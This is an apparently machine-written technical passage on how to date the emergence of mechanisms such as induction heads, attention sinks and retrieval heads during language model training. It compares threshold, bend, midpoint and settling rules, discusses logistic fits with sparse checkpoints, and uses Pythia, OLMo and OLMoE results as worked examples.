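The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct token, so it has already fallen halfway when that probability is only 0.0045. The chance of getting five independent tokens right is the fifth power of the chance of getting one right, so it stays low until each token is nearly certain. It also rises more steeply, going from 10 to 90 percent over a 2.3-fold increase in steps, compared with 3-fold for a single token.

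Accuracy on a single test item changes only when the correct token becomes the top guess, so here it lags the loss by almost 600 steps, though it still jumps before the probability reaches its midpoint. Over many items with different competing tokens, the separate jumps average into an S-shaped curve.

Aoyama and colleagues fitted their formula for the date of induction heads to each of four scores separately. With Pythia's batch size and context length, the formulas give step 324 for the average rank of the correct token, 409 for the prefix-matching score (390 with rounded coefficients), 425 for the head's direct contribution to the correct token and 451 for accuracy. With batches of 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens, they give step 2,900 for the prefix-matching score and 9,200 for accuracy. The accuracy date is therefore about 10 percent later than the prefix-matching date in the first case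 and more than three times as late in the second, so no fixed correction converts one date into the other. The order of the scores also changes, since the average rank gives the earliest date with Pythia's settings but a later date than the prefix-matching score in the second case.

### Are sudden jumps an artefact of the metric?

Researchers have publicly disputed the effect of the metric on a related kind of curve, which plots scores against the size or total compute of different models. In 2022 Wei and colleagues described "emergent abilities", where small models score near chance on a task and larger ones suddenly succeed. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that many of these jumps came from the choice of metric. As *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) recounts, they showed that accuracy can jump while the probability of a correct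 answer rises smoothly, and that some jumps disappeared when they plotted the results with continuous metrics.

Their claim was that if an ability counts as emergent because nobody could have predicted it, that reason no longer holds once a continuous metric makes it predictable. This is narrower than the slogan that emergence is an illusion. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) points out that they didn't tell researchers to stop using accuracy.

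Later work mostly accepts this mechanism. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatise on deep learning theory, uses a threshold on a smooth score as its standard example of an apparent jump. It recommends replacing exact-match accuracy where possible, then varying the prompts and task difficulty and looking for internal measures that change before the visible jump. Researchers disagree about how many cases the mechanism explains. Barez and colleagues conclude that metric choice accounts for some reported jumps but not all, because sharp transitions also appear in continuous metrics, in the loss on individual examples and in internal representations during single training runs.

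*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), one of the more direct replies, tests intermediate checkpoints on two multiple-choice exams, MMLU in English and C-Eval in Chinese. It compares accuracy with two continuous scores, the probability of the correct option and the Brier score. The Brier score is the squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the true answer, summed over the options, and equals 0.75 for a model that gives four options equal probability. All three scores stay near chance until the training loss falls below a certain level, and then improve. The models had 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, according to the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025).

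That is decent evidence against the claim that thresholds create every jump, particularly because Schaeffer and colleagues had also used the Brier score. But a continuous score can still change sharply where the loss does not. In the table above, the loss has completed half of its fall by step 310, when the probability is still close to zero.

*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) makes a different check on models that learn addition. Its continuous counterpart to exact match is the largest loss on any single token of the answer. Runs from different seeds still fall into separate clusters on this score, so a cutoff alone did not create the clusters. (The largest loss is a harsh score, though, since one bad token is enough to spoil it.)

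Even where a jump is real, its date depends on the score used to measure it. Probability and loss are both continuous, yet their midpoints in the invented example are almost 900 steps apart. A date should therefore be reported with the score that produced it, whichever side of the dispute one takes.

### Raising the threshold

If we date the mechanism by when the best head's score crosses a threshold, the same training run of the invented model gives step 512 for a threshold of 0.4, step 1,000 for 0.5 and step 2,000 for 0.8. A threshold of 0.95 gives no date, because the best head's score levels off at about 0.92.

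A count of heads is less predictable because a higher threshold delays some heads and excludes others. For example, raising the threshold from 0.4 to 0.6 might make twelve heads qualify 15 percent later, while the eight slowest level off below 0.6 and never qualify.

| Definition of "appeared" | Threshold 0.4 | Threshold 0.6 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 heads qualify | 1,200 | 1,380 |
| 15 heads qualify | 1,579 | never |
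| Half of the final number qualify | 1,200 | 1,117 |

Raising the threshold delays the date at which ten heads qualify, but it moves the midpoint earlier because only the faster heads remain in the count. A paper that reports midpoints at several thresholds should therefore report the plateaus too.

The threshold must also exceed what a head could score by chance. Aoyama and colleagues simulated random attention for three models with very short contexts, where a head has few tokens to choose from. To beat chance at the 1 percent level, a score had to reach 0.72 with a context of 4 tokens, 0.35 with 8 and 0.16 with 16. A threshold of 0.4 would have been too low for the 4-token context and stricter than necessary for the 16-token context. They concluded that none of the three models had formed induction heads, although the 4-token model's scores looked high.

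### Threshold crossings

Researchers have several rules for getting a date from a curve. Applied to the smooth curve of the invented model, without noise or gaps between checkpoints, the rules already disagree:

| Rule | Step |
| --- | --- |
| First crossing of 1 head | 575 |
| First knot of a three-piece linear fit in log step | 626 |
| Greatest change of slope, plain-step axis | 684 |
| Greatest change of slope, log-step axis | 863 |
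| Midpoint crossing | 1,200 |
| Count stays within 2 heads of all later values | 2,078 |

The simplest rule dates emergence to the first checkpoint where a score passes a threshold. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) applies a version of this rule to Pythia, using the point when the correct token becomes the model's top guess. The method checks the final checkpoint first. If the model succeeds there, a binary search finds the first success in about eight tests instead of 154, and the date is set halfway between that checkpoint and the one before it. For the yes/no curve of the invented model, with a "no" at step 256 and a "yes" at step 512, this gives step 384.

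Binary search works only if a capability stays once it has appeared. If the capability appears, disappears and reappears, the search can land on either appearance. If a model learns the capability and then loses it, the search counts the model as never having had it. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026), the best prefix-matching score of the 70-million-parameter Pythia model drops from 0.93 to 0.36 by 67 billion tokens, or about step 32,000. With a threshold of 0.4, that model would have an induction head and then lose it.

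Noise makes the date of the first crossing too early. If each checkpoint before the rise has a 2 percent chance of passing the threshold by accident, the chance of at least one false crossing in 30 independent checkpoints is 45 percent, and it rises with more checkpoints. Requiring two crossings in a row cuts the chance to about 1 percent under the same assumption, but neighbouring checkpoints have similar weights and so probably share some of their errors. A stricter rule requires the score to stay above the threshold for the rest of training, but a late dip can then make the date much later.

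### Bends in the curve

Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, looked for the sharpest bend instead of a threshold. For a score *f* and a chosen distance Δ, their break point is

$$\text{break}(f,\Delta) = \arg\max_t \Big( \big[f(t+\Delta)-f(t)\big] - \big[f(t)-f(t-\Delta)\big] \Big)$$

The rule compares the change over the next Δ steps with the change over the last Δ steps and picks the step where the difference is greatest. This step approximates the point of maximum acceleration, so the rule dates the onset. If there is no checkpoint Δ steps away, Chen and colleagues infer a value from the available checkpoints.

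Chen and colleagues trained BERT, a model that fills in masked words, from three seeds. They measured how well individual attention heads pick out grammatical relations, such as which noun an adjective modifies, and how accurately the model tells grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. The attention score rose sharply at a consistent time in all three runs, and accuracy began to rise faster soon afterwards. Both changes occurred during a steep drop in the loss that lasted 20,000 to 30,000 steps. They remained visible when the researchers used continuous metrics, and when they plotted the scores against the size of the weights instead of the training step.

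When they penalized attention between grammatically related words, the complex grammatical abilities did not develop. This is much better evidence of dependence than the order in which two curves bend. When they rewarded such attention, grammatical accuracy bent upwards after the attention score did, but before that score reached its plateau. If they had dated the attention pattern from the plateau, grammatical accuracy would have seemed to come first.

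The rule has several weaknesses:

- It depends on the axis and on Δ. With a plain-step axis and a very small Δ, the invented curve bends most at step 684, when about 10 percent of the rise is complete. In log step, the bend is at 863 and 21 percent. With Δ = 500 on the plain axis the answer is about step 650. With Δ = 1,000 it is step 1,000, simply because no earlier step has a full window on both sides.
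- It amplifies noise. The expression combines three measurements with weights 1, −2 and 1, so independent errors in the scores grow by a factor of about 2.4.
- For a falling curve such as the loss, the formula as written finds where the drop levels off, so the sign has to be reversed to find where it starts.
- Every curve has a largest bend, even if nothing emerges. The models that Chen and colleagues penalized showed neither onset clearly, but the formula would still have returned a step for each.

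A three-piece linear fit uses more of the curve. It approximates the flat start, the rise and the plateau with straight lines, and the onset is the first knot, where the first two lines meet. Aoyama and colleagues dated induction heads this way. The second knot gives a completion date. If the outer lines are flat and the step is on a log scale, the best fit to the invented curve has its knots at about steps 626 and 2,299.

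Such a fit has six parameters if all three slopes are free, and the invented model has only five checkpoints. The fit also needs data from before the rise to determine the first line. A knot, like the sharpest bend, exists whether or not the mechanism does, so Aoyama and colleagues had to use the separate test against chance to exclude their three short-context models.

### Midpoint crossings and the dip in OLMo-2

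A midpoint crossing is the step at which the measured curve passes the level halfway between its two plateaus. The researcher does not need to fit a curve to find it, but has to decide where the plateaus are.

*Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* uses this rule to date the rise in the number of retrieval heads in OLMo-2 7B, from checkpoints about 84 billion tokens apart. In the test, the model must retrieve a random five-character passphrase hidden in a long text. A head counts as a retrieval head if its strongest attention falls on the passphrase in more than a tenth of the trials. The rule places the rise, from about 100 heads to 300 or more, at step 480,000, after 2.014 trillion tokens. The paper calls this an onset, although the rule finds a midpoint. The difference is small here because the rise is abrupt.

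At step 700,000 the count drops to 112 and then recovers to its earlier level. The dip doesn't affect the midpoint rule's date, because the count first crossed the midpoint long before. According to the paper, a rule based on the largest difference between neighbouring checkpoints would have picked the recovery. The sharpest-bend rule would have failed too. With counts of at least 300 on either side, the bend at the dip is at least 300 + 300 − 2 × 112 = 376 heads, while a rise from about 100 heads to at most 449 can't produce a bend of more than about 349. A rule that requires the count to stay above the midpoint for the rest of training would also fail, giving a date of about step 720,000, a trillion tokens after the first crossing.

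So the midpoint rule gives a stable date for the rise in this run, but the rise may not be when retrieval heads first appeared. About 100 heads already qualify early in the series, whose first checkpoint comes after 84 billion tokens of training. Unless they qualified in the untrained model, those heads formed before the first checkpoint, and 2.014 trillion tokens is the date of a second rise.

The finished model has only 81 to 95 retrieval heads, fewer than before the rise. The paper doesn't explain the difference, though it describes the same detection procedure for the checkpoints and the finished model. Many heads may have dropped out after the last measured checkpoint, or some setting may have differed. Which heads are selected also depends on the score. When the paper ranks OLMo-2's heads by a stricter copying score and takes the same number from the top, 47 percent of the heads in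 either set are in both. The paper doesn't repeat the dating with the stricter score.

### Smooth curves without a fixed shape

Some curves have too many peaks and dips for any of these rules to work on the raw points, and a logistic would smooth away real changes. Chang, Tu and Bergen (2023) found such curves in *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training* when they followed individual tokens instead of averaging over every occurrence of a word. They trained GPT-2 models with 124 million parameters from five seeds and recorded the surprisal of a million tokens at 222 checkpoints. Many tokens became easier to predict, then harder, then easier again.

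Chang and colleagues replaced the sigmoid of the earlier word-learning study with a generalized additive model, a flexible curve whose shape comes from the data. They built the curve from 25 linear segments and smoothed it so that it doesn't follow every fluctuation. They kept the cutoff halfway between chance and the lowest surprisal, and dated learning to the first training step at which the curve passes it. To measure how much the model forgets, they added up all the later increases along the curve.

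The dates were fairly reproducible, with an average correlation of 0.84 between runs. They correlated weakly with forgetting (0.14), so reporting the dates alone would have left out most of the information about it.

The flexible curve needs many checkpoints, and the date depends on how strongly the curve is smoothed. The curve's lowest point sets the halfway level, and that point may be a brief dip if the model later forgets the token. The rule takes the first crossing of that level, so a token learned at step 10,000 and soon forgotten for good gets the same date as one learned at the same step and retained.

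### Waiting for the curve to settle

Ficarra, Cotterell and Warstadt (2025), in *A Distributional Perspective on Word Learning in Neural Language Models*, argue that threshold crossings suit only curves that move in roughly one direction. They trained GPT-2 models on three datasets, two of them meant to resemble what children hear or read, and followed about 300 common words with nine different scores. Four of the nine scores had no consistent direction of change. Ficarra and colleagues therefore dated a word by when its curve settles. For a score *f* and a tolerance ε, the date is the earliest step *t* for which

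$$\max_{s,\,s' \ge t} \big| f(s) - f(s') \big| < \varepsilon$$

so that no two values from *t* onwards differ by ε or more. They call this a Cauchy criterion, after the mathematical test for whether a sequence converges. It works for a curve of any shape, but it dates completion. In the invented example, a tolerance of 2 heads gives step 2,078 and a tolerance of 1 head gives step 2,505.

The tolerance determined how many words received a date. Nearly all the curves settled at a tolerance of 0.15, but at smaller tolerances up to half failed to settle in the models trained on the smallest dataset, 29 million tokens of speech to children. For words whose curves did settle, different tolerances mostly gave highly correlated dates. Ficarra and colleagues used 0.07 for their main results.

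The choice of score mattered more. On a log-step axis scaled from 0 to 1, one model learned "the" at 0.45 when the score was surprisal in places where the word belongs, and at 0.94 when it was surprisal in places where another word belongs. For "water", two of the nine scores never settled. Dates from most pairs of scores were weakly or even negatively correlated, though three scores based on places where the word belongs agreed fairly well.

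Ficarra and colleagues left it to later research to compare their settling rule with thresholds on curves that both can date. Their study therefore shows that the rule can date curves that a threshold can't, but not that it gives better dates when both work. They also note mixed evidence on whether the choice of threshold matters, since Ma, Wang and Chai (2024), unlike Chang and Bergen, found that it made an important difference.

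A settling date also depends on when training stops. The last checkpoint always meets the formula's condition as written, because there is no later one to compare it with, and steps just before the end meet it easily. The score for inappropriate contexts gave late dates, between 0.88 and 0.94, for all eight words that Ficarra and colleagues examined closely. Those words may settle together, but curves still drifting when training ends would give similar dates.

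### When one logistic is the wrong curve

A fitting program will return a midpoint for almost any set of points. Suppose the invented model's 20 heads form in two waves of ten, with midpoints at steps 600 and 2,400 and a slope of 8 for each wave. A single logistic with its plateaus fixed at 0 and 20 then has a slope of about 1.9. Its midpoint is still step 1,200, which now falls in the lull between the waves.

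The residuals, the measured values minus the fitted ones, reveal the mistake:

| Step | Actual heads | Fitted heads | Residual |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 300 | 0.0 | 1.3 | −1.3 |
| 424 | 0.6 | 2.4 | −1.8 |
| 600 | 5.0 | 4.2 | +0.8 |
| 849 | 9.4 | 6.8 | +2.6 |
| 1,200 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 0.0 |
| 1,697 | 10.6 | 13.2 | −2.6 |
| 2,400 | 15.0 | 15.8 | −0.8 |
| 3,394 | 19.4 | 17.6 | +1.8 |
| 4,800 | 20.0 | 18.7 | +1.3 |

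The signs of the residuals come in blocks, with two negative, then two positive, then two negative, then two positive. A suitable curve with independent errors would leave the signs mixed. The fit would still look tolerable on a plot, because no residual is larger than 3 heads. The blocks suggest that the curve is unsuitable but don't prove it, because the checkpoints of one run are not independent. A second run with the same blocks at the same steps would be much stronger evidence.

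If a curve overshoots or falls after its rise, the fitted plateau lies between the peak and the later level, so the residuals are positive just after the rise and negative at the end. A plateau fitted below the peak also moves the estimated date earlier. If a fit to the 70-million-parameter Pythia model put the plateau at 0.645, halfway between the peak of 0.93 and the later level of 0.36, the halfway level would drop from 0.465 to about 0.32. On a rise with a slope of 4, that would make the date about 15 percent too early.

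One remedy for such a curve is to add a second logistic for the fall:

$$y(t) = A + \frac{L-A}{1+(t_1/t)^{k_1}} - \frac{D}{1+(t_2/t)^{k_2}}$$

Here *t*₁ and *t*₂ are the midpoints of the rise and the fall, *k*₁ and *k*₂ are their slopes, and *D* is the size of the fall. For two rises, the last term has a plus sign. The curve has seven parameters, so fitting it requires well over seven checkpoints, with several in each transition. With fewer checkpoints, researchers can fit the rise alone and report the later fall separately, as long as they don't choose the rule for where the rise ends based on the date it produces.

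The invented model's five checkpoints are too few even for the residual check. A single logistic with both plateaus free has four parameters, which leaves one degree of freedom for the five residuals, so almost any smooth rise would seem to fit.

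## How checkpoint spacing limits the midpoint

Xu measured Pythia 1B at steps 256, 512, 3,000 and 10,000. At those checkpoints the invented model has 0, 1, 20 and 20 qualifying heads. Fitting a logistic to these counts, with the plateaus fixed at 0 and 20, gives a midpoint of 512, but the true midpoint is 1,200. The error arises because almost the whole rise happens between steps 512 and 3,000, where there are no checkpoints, and not because of the counts or the choice of curve.

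### How one head moves the date from 512 to 3,000

Nineteen of the 20 heads qualified somewhere between steps 512 and 3,000, and the counts don't narrow this down. This is interval censoring, where an observer knows only that an event fell between two inspections. Its effect on a fit is easiest to see if no head has qualified by step 512, so that the counts are 0, 0, 20 and 20. The binomial log-likelihood is then

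$$\ell = 20\,\big[\ln(1-p(256)) + \ln(1-p(512)) + \ln p(3000) + \ln p(10000)\big], \qquad p(t) = \frac{1}{1+(t_{50}/t)^k}$$

No term can be greater than zero, so the log-likelihood cannot exceed 0. For any midpoint in the gap, such as 700 or 2,900, raising the slope *k* makes (*t*₅₀/512)^*k* grow without limit and (*t*₅₀/3000)^*k* shrink towards 0, so the log-likelihood approaches 0 without reaching it. Because the data are separated in this way, every midpoint in the gap fits equally well and no finite slope fits best.

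A single partial count gives the fit a definite midpoint, but a bad one. With counts of 0, 1, 20 and 20, the best conceivable curve has *p* = 0.05 at step 512, which requires (*t*₅₀/512)^*k* = 19. With counts of 0, 0, 19 and 20 it has *p* = 0.95 at step 3,000, which requires (3000/*t*₅₀)^*k* = 19. So

$$t_{50} = 512 \cdot 19^{1/k} \qquad \text{or} \qquad t_{50} = 3000 \cdot 19^{-1/k}$$

| Slope | Midpoint for 0, 1, 20, 20 | Midpoint for 0, 0, 19, 20 |
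| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 1,069 | 1,437 |
| 10 | 687 | 2,235 |
| 20 | 593 | 2,589 |
| 100 | 527 | 2,913 |

All these curves match the partial count exactly. Steeper curves also fit the other three checkpoints better, so the likelihood keeps rising with steepness and the midpoint moves to the edge of the gap. The estimated date is step 512 with one early head and step 3,000, nearly six times as late, with one late head.

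The evidence for either edge is weak. The counts 0, 1, 20 and 20 are only 1.9 times as probable under the infinitely steep curve at step 512 as under the true curve. Counting each head once, in the interval where it first qualifies, gives the same limit.

Two partial counts are enough to estimate both the midpoint and the slope here. Counts of 0, 1, 19 and 20 give a midpoint of about 1,250 and a slope of about 3.4.

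### What fitting software reports

When the best-fitting slope is infinite, fitting programs still return a finite one. They improve the fit in small increments and stop when the improvement falls below some tolerance, so the slope they return depends on where they stop and doesn't describe the model. Suppose a program fitting 0, 0, 20 and 20 stops when the log odds are −20 at step 512 and 20 at step 3,000. The slope is then 22.6, with a standard error of about 3,900. If the program continues until the log odds are −30 and 30, the slope is 34 and the standard error is about 585,000.

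The midpoint can be equally arbitrary. If a least-squares program starts from a midpoint of 1,500 and a slope of 30, the curve already fits those counts to within a millionth of a head, so the program returns 1,500. It would also have returned another starting value in the gap unchanged.

Only some programs warn that fitted probabilities are numerically 0 or 1. A simple test is to refit with a tighter convergence tolerance. If the slope grows, the data are probably separated.

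Researchers who abandon the fit often report the centre of the gap between checkpoints instead. For checkpoints at steps 512 and 3,000, the arithmetic centre is 1,756 and the geometric centre, the square root of their product, is 1,239. The geometric centre is the natural choice on a log axis because it is the same factor (2.42) from either end. It is close to the true midpoint of 1,200 here, but only by chance, since a rise at step 600 or step 2,800 could have produced the same counts. The arithmetic centre is 42 percent later than the geometric one in this case, but would be only 6 percent later if the two checkpoints differed by a factor of two.

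### How much each checkpoint adds

The same likelihood shows which checkpoints matter. Assume that the slope is known and write θ for ln *t*₅₀. Since *dp*/*d*θ = −*kp*(1 − *p*), the derivative of the log-likelihood is

$$\frac{d\ell}{d\theta} = -k \sum_j \big(n_j - N p_j\big)$$

where *n*ⱼ of *N* heads qualify at checkpoint *j*. If the counts are independent, the variance of this derivative is *k*² Σ *Np*ⱼ(1 − *p*ⱼ). This is the Fisher information, and its inverse square root approximates the standard error:

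$$\text{SE}(\ln t_{50}) \approx \frac{1}{k\sqrt{\sum_j N p_j (1-p_j)}}$$

A checkpoint where half the heads qualify contributes *N*/4 to the sum, and a checkpoint on either plateau contributes almost nothing. Pythia's published grid would give the invented model these contributions:

| Checkpoints | Contribution to the sum |
| --- | --- |
| 256 | 0.04 |
| 512 | 0.62 |
| 1,000 | 4.39 |
| 2,000 | 2.03 |
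| 3,000 | 0.49 |
| 4,000 to 143,000 (140 checkpoints) | 0.31 in total |

With the five checkpoints from 256 to 3,000, the sum is 7.57 and the standard error of ln *t*₅₀ is 0.091, or about 9 percent of the midpoint. Without steps 1,000 and 2,000, the standard error rises to about 23 percent. Estimating the slope as well hardly changes either figure, because each grid has informative checkpoints on both sides of the midpoint.

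Both figures are too optimistic, for different reasons. The formula treats the counts as separate experiments, so it promises any precision you like if you save enough checkpoints during the rise. But a single run has only 20 switching times. Even someone who knew all of them exactly would have a standard error of

$$\frac{1}{k}\sqrt{\frac{3}{N}}$$

under the logistic model, or 9.7 percent, which is already worse than the 9.1 percent that the formula promises from five checkpoints. If each head counts once, the five checkpoints give about 11 percent and the sparser grid 24 percent. For a mechanism with 4 heads instead of 20, the floor is 22 percent however densely the developers saved.

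A worse problem with the 23 percent figure is that a standard error of this kind describes the curvature around a best fit, and is of little use here because there usually isn't a best fit. If someone drew many sets of independent counts from the true curve at steps 256, 512, 3,000 and 10,000, about three quarters of the sets would be separated and have no finite slope.

Psychologists have long had this difficulty with psychometric functions, S-shaped curves that relate an observer's performance to the strength of a stimulus. Wichmann and Hill (2001), in *The psychometric function*, warn that traditional estimates of variability become accurate only as the data grow, and that psychophysical data sets are typically small. The paper covers bootstrap confidence intervals and the choice of stimulus levels. Both matter for training curves too, because a bootstrap can't recover a rise that the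 checkpoints missed.

Knowing the slope in advance would make the midpoint estimate much more accurate. If the slope were known from similar models to be 4, the counts 0, 1, 20 and 20 would give a midpoint of 1,021 instead of 512. An estimate of 1,021 is 15 percent too early, which is well within the expected error.

### Many late checkpoints can do harm

The formula gives a standard error of 8.9 percent using all 154 Pythia checkpoints and 9.1 percent using only the five from steps 256 to 3,000. The other 149 checkpoints do very little to help date this rise, though they do improve the estimate of the plateau.

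If the plateau isn't flat, late checkpoints bias the midpoint estimate instead of improving it. Suppose four of the invented model's heads drop out before step 10,000. Of Pythia's 154 checkpoints, 134 are at step 10,000 or later, so a fit with a free plateau settles near 16 heads and puts the midpoint near the step where the count passes 8, at about step 1,084, which is 10 percent too early. More late checkpoints would only narrow the uncertainty around the wrong plateau. If the plateau is fixed at 20, the fit can only account for the missing heads by flattening the whole curve.

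A real case comes from a side analysis of Pythia 1B, in which Xu counted the heads whose attention to the induction target exceeds a noise floor (the 99th percentile of scores for randomly chosen targets).

| Step | 1,000 | 5,000 | 20,000 | 80,000 | 143,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Heads above the noise floor | 20 | 33 | 33 | 43 | 33 |

By step 1,000 the model had passed the halfway level if the plateau is 33 heads (halfway is 16.5), but not if it is 43 (halfway is 21.5). One remedy is to keep only log-spaced checkpoints after the rise, so that the last nine tenths of training don't outweigh the rise itself in the fit.

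### "Sharp" and "gradual" in Xu's three models

Xu planned ten log-spaced checkpoints for each of Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE. The published list has nine for Pythia, nine for OLMo and eight for OLMoE, and omits at least one OLMoE checkpoint that the paper's text uses. At each checkpoint, Xu ran the model on 2,000 synthetic sequences of 256 tokens and compared every head's attention to particular targets with its attention elsewhere. Besides induction heads, Xu looked for attention sinks, which are heads that put most of their attention on the first token regardless of the content. A head counts as a sink if its attention to the first token is at least 30 times the baseline.

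| Model | Share of heads that are sinks (tokens of training) |
| --- | --- |
| Pythia 1B | 0% (1.1 billion), 10.9% (6.3 billion), 29.7% (21 billion), 46.1% (80 billion), 57.8% (300 billion) |
| OLMo 1B | 0% (52 billion), 7.4% (117 billion), 70.3% (264 billion), 80.9% (1,350 billion) |
| OLMoE | 3.5% (20 billion), 42.2% (104 billion), 50.8% (419 billion), 69.9% (838 billion), 75.8% (5,117 billion) |

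The two checkpoints on either side of OLMo's rise from 7 to 70 percent don't show how sharp the rise was. A logistic with a plateau of 80.9 percent passes through both points with a slope of about 5.1, hardly steeper than the invented model's 4, but a sudden jump on a single day of training would fit just as well. Xu describes the rise in OLMo as a sharp phase transition and the other two as gradual ramps, but acknowledges that the underlying transition could be sharper or smoother than it looks.

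The contrast with Pythia is better supported. Wide checkpoint spacing can hide how fast a rise was, but Pythia's share was at intermediate levels at three checkpoints, so its rise can't have been a single jump. It went from 19 to 80 percent of its final level over a 13-fold increase in tokens, whereas OLMo went from 9 to 87 percent of its final level within a 2.3-fold increase.

Even this depends on the log axis. OLMo's jump spans 147 billion tokens, while Pythia's rise from 10.9 to 46.1 percent spans 73 billion. Averaged over those intervals, OLMo gained about 0.43 percentage points per billion tokens and Pythia about 0.48. On a linear axis, then, these measurements don't show that OLMo's "sharp" transition was faster than Pythia's.

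Leaving out just two checkpoints, at 6.3 and 21 billion tokens, also makes the Pythia curve look sharp, because the share then rises from 0 to 46 percent between neighbouring checkpoints.

Xu describes OLMo's two checkpoints, at steps 56,000 and 126,000, as adjacent published ones, but Ai2 announces checkpoints for every 1,000 steps in its *Model Card for OLMo 1B July 2024* (2024). If Ai2 released them as planned, 69 more lie between those two, and measuring a few of them would answer most of the question. Xu attributes the difference between OLMo and OLMoE to architecture, reasoning that both trained on the DCLM dataset. According to the model card, however, this OLMo model trained on Dolma 1.7, so the two models would differ in data as well.

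Xu's dates for individual milestones are the first checkpoints at which the model meets them. They are the late ends of these intervals, in billions of tokens:

| Model | At least 3 induction heads | At least half of all heads are sinks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia 1B | 1.1 to 6.3 | 80 to 300 |
| OLMo 1B | 10 to 23 | 117 to 264 |
| OLMoE | up to 20 | 104 to 419 |

Xu's claim that induction heads form long before sinks in the two OLMo-family models rests on these dates. Xu also reports that the participation ratio, a spectral measure of how varied a head's output is, rises before the head becomes an induction head. For Pythia's strongest induction head, Xu puts the lead at about 12-fold in tokens. But the participation ratio jumped somewhere between 0.13 and 0.54 billion tokens, and the head's attention score passed its threshold somewhere between 1.07 and 6.29 billion, so the lead could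 be anywhere from 2-fold to 47-fold.

A single extra checkpoint can narrow such an interval a lot. The side analysis of the noise floor happens to include step 1,000, or 2.1 billion tokens. At that step the strongest head in Pythia 1B already scored 125 times the baseline, well above Xu's threshold of 50 for induction heads. The first induction head had therefore qualified by 2.1 billion tokens, although the main series shows a strong one only at 6.3 billion. (Xu's milestone requires three such heads, which may still have come later.)

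### Which heads does the grid catch?

The low overlap between the early and final induction circuits also depends on the checkpoints, because Xu takes the early circuit from the first checkpoint at which any head passes the screen. For OLMoE that is the first published checkpoint, so the published checkpoints cannot show which heads appeared and disappeared before it. The overlap stays low when the threshold changes, between 0.2 and 0.5 for thresholds from 30 to 100 times the baseline.

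OLMoE's two strongest early induction heads scored 165 and 156 times the baseline but ended at 3 and 1 times, while a Pythia head that was not in the early circuit finished at 113 times. In OLMo, heads joined late but none dropped out. Unlike induction heads, no head that became a sink stopped being one in any of the three models. A count of sinks therefore includes every head that has become one, while a count of induction heads can miss those that have dropped out.

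Xu also knocked out the heads that had dropped out of the count to check whether they had stopped contributing. In Pythia, removing them lowered accuracy on the induction task by 10.2 percentage points when the circuit first formed and had no effect by the end of training. In OLMoE, removing them still lowered accuracy by 4 points at the end. The two strongest had switched to attending to the previous occurrence of the current token, which is a step in the same computation, so a head can drop out of the count and still be part of the circuit. The late results are somewhat fragile because the finished models solve only 4 to 5 percent of the synthetic task, but Xu did compare them with the effect of removing random heads from the same layers.

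### The first checkpoint can decide what there is to find

In *Learning to Read Out*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) found a stronger effect of the checkpoint grid when they studied the unembedding matrix. This last layer of weights has one row per token, and the model scores a token by multiplying its row with the final hidden state (the network's internal summary of the text so far). The researchers described the rows with a sparse dictionary, a large set of shared directions called features. Each row uses only a few of them. They fitted one dictionary jointly to 32 checkpoints to follow each feature's strength through training.

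In Pythia 1B, 24.1 percent of the features were strong near the start of training and weak later. OLMo-2 7B had few such features, but its first checkpoint in the study was at step 150. To test whether the missing early checkpoints could explain the difference, He and colleagues fitted a new dictionary to 32 checkpoints of the same Pythia model, starting at step 256. The share of early-decaying features fell from 24.1 to 0.02 percent.

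Cutting off the start of each curve doesn't explain this. When He and colleagues looked at the original dictionary's features only from step 256 onwards, 25.4 percent still counted as early-decaying. The new fit had found different features, 91 percent of which were strongest at the first checkpoint and never fell below half that strength. If a curve peaks at the first checkpoint, its rise probably came earlier, and a logistic fit would have no data on the lower plateau.

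The same paper reports a null result that could be due to a coarse checkpoint grid. He and colleagues trained models with 31 million parameters and recorded the checkpoint at which the median feature peaks. Each fourfold increase in the unembedding's learning rate moved that peak one checkpoint earlier, from step 128 to 64 to 32. Halving the warm-up left the peak at the same checkpoint, but these checkpoints are a factor of two apart, so a smaller shift could go unnoticed. If the timing of circuits depended on accumulated learning rate, halving the warm-up would move an event during warm-up by a factor of only 1.41. He and colleagues say that the timing is unchanged "on our checkpoint grid".

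Even a denser grid leaves some ambiguity in this period. The unembedding of the Pythia models reorganizes most between about steps 512 and 1,600, and until then the outputs can lag behind the hidden states. In Pythia 6.9B at step 512, a simple classifier could tell from the hidden state with almost perfect accuracy whether a subject was singular or plural, while the model's own choice between "is" and "are" was still at chance. When the ability appears in the model's outputs therefore depends partly on when the unembedding reorganizes.

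### Thin the grid and refit

Researchers can't add checkpoints that nobody saved, but they can remove some and see whether the date moves. The invented model's counts of 0, 1, 7, 18 and 20 give these binomial fits, with the plateau fixed at 20:

| Checkpoints kept | Midpoint | Slope |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All five | 1,139 | 4.2 |
| 512 and 2,000 | 1,117 | 3.8 |
| 256, 1,000 and 3,000 | 1,000 | no finite value |
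| 256, 512 and 3,000 | 512 | no finite value |

When checkpoints are removed and the curve is refitted, the midpoint stays fairly stable as long as one checkpoint remains in the steep part. The slope does not, so it is too unreliable to support a claim that the change was sudden. If removing a single checkpoint moves the midpoint from 1,139 to 512 or makes the slope extremely large, the original fit depended on that checkpoint. A fit that stays stable is only limited evidence, because removing checkpoints tests coarser spacing, and finer spacing might still reveal two separate rises or a dip.

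When the fit fails the check, the data justify reporting only the interval that brackets the midpoint. The invented model had fewer than 10 qualifying heads at step 512 and more than 10 at step 3,000, so it passed its halfway count of 10 between those steps. This interval doesn't depend on a fitted slope or an assumed curve shape, provided that the count crosses 10 only once.

### Penalizing the slope

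Some analyses need a number all the same. A standard remedy for separation is the penalty that the statistician David Firth proposed, which adds a term to the log-likelihood:

$$\ell^*(\theta, k) = \ell(\theta, k) + \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\det I(\theta, k)$$

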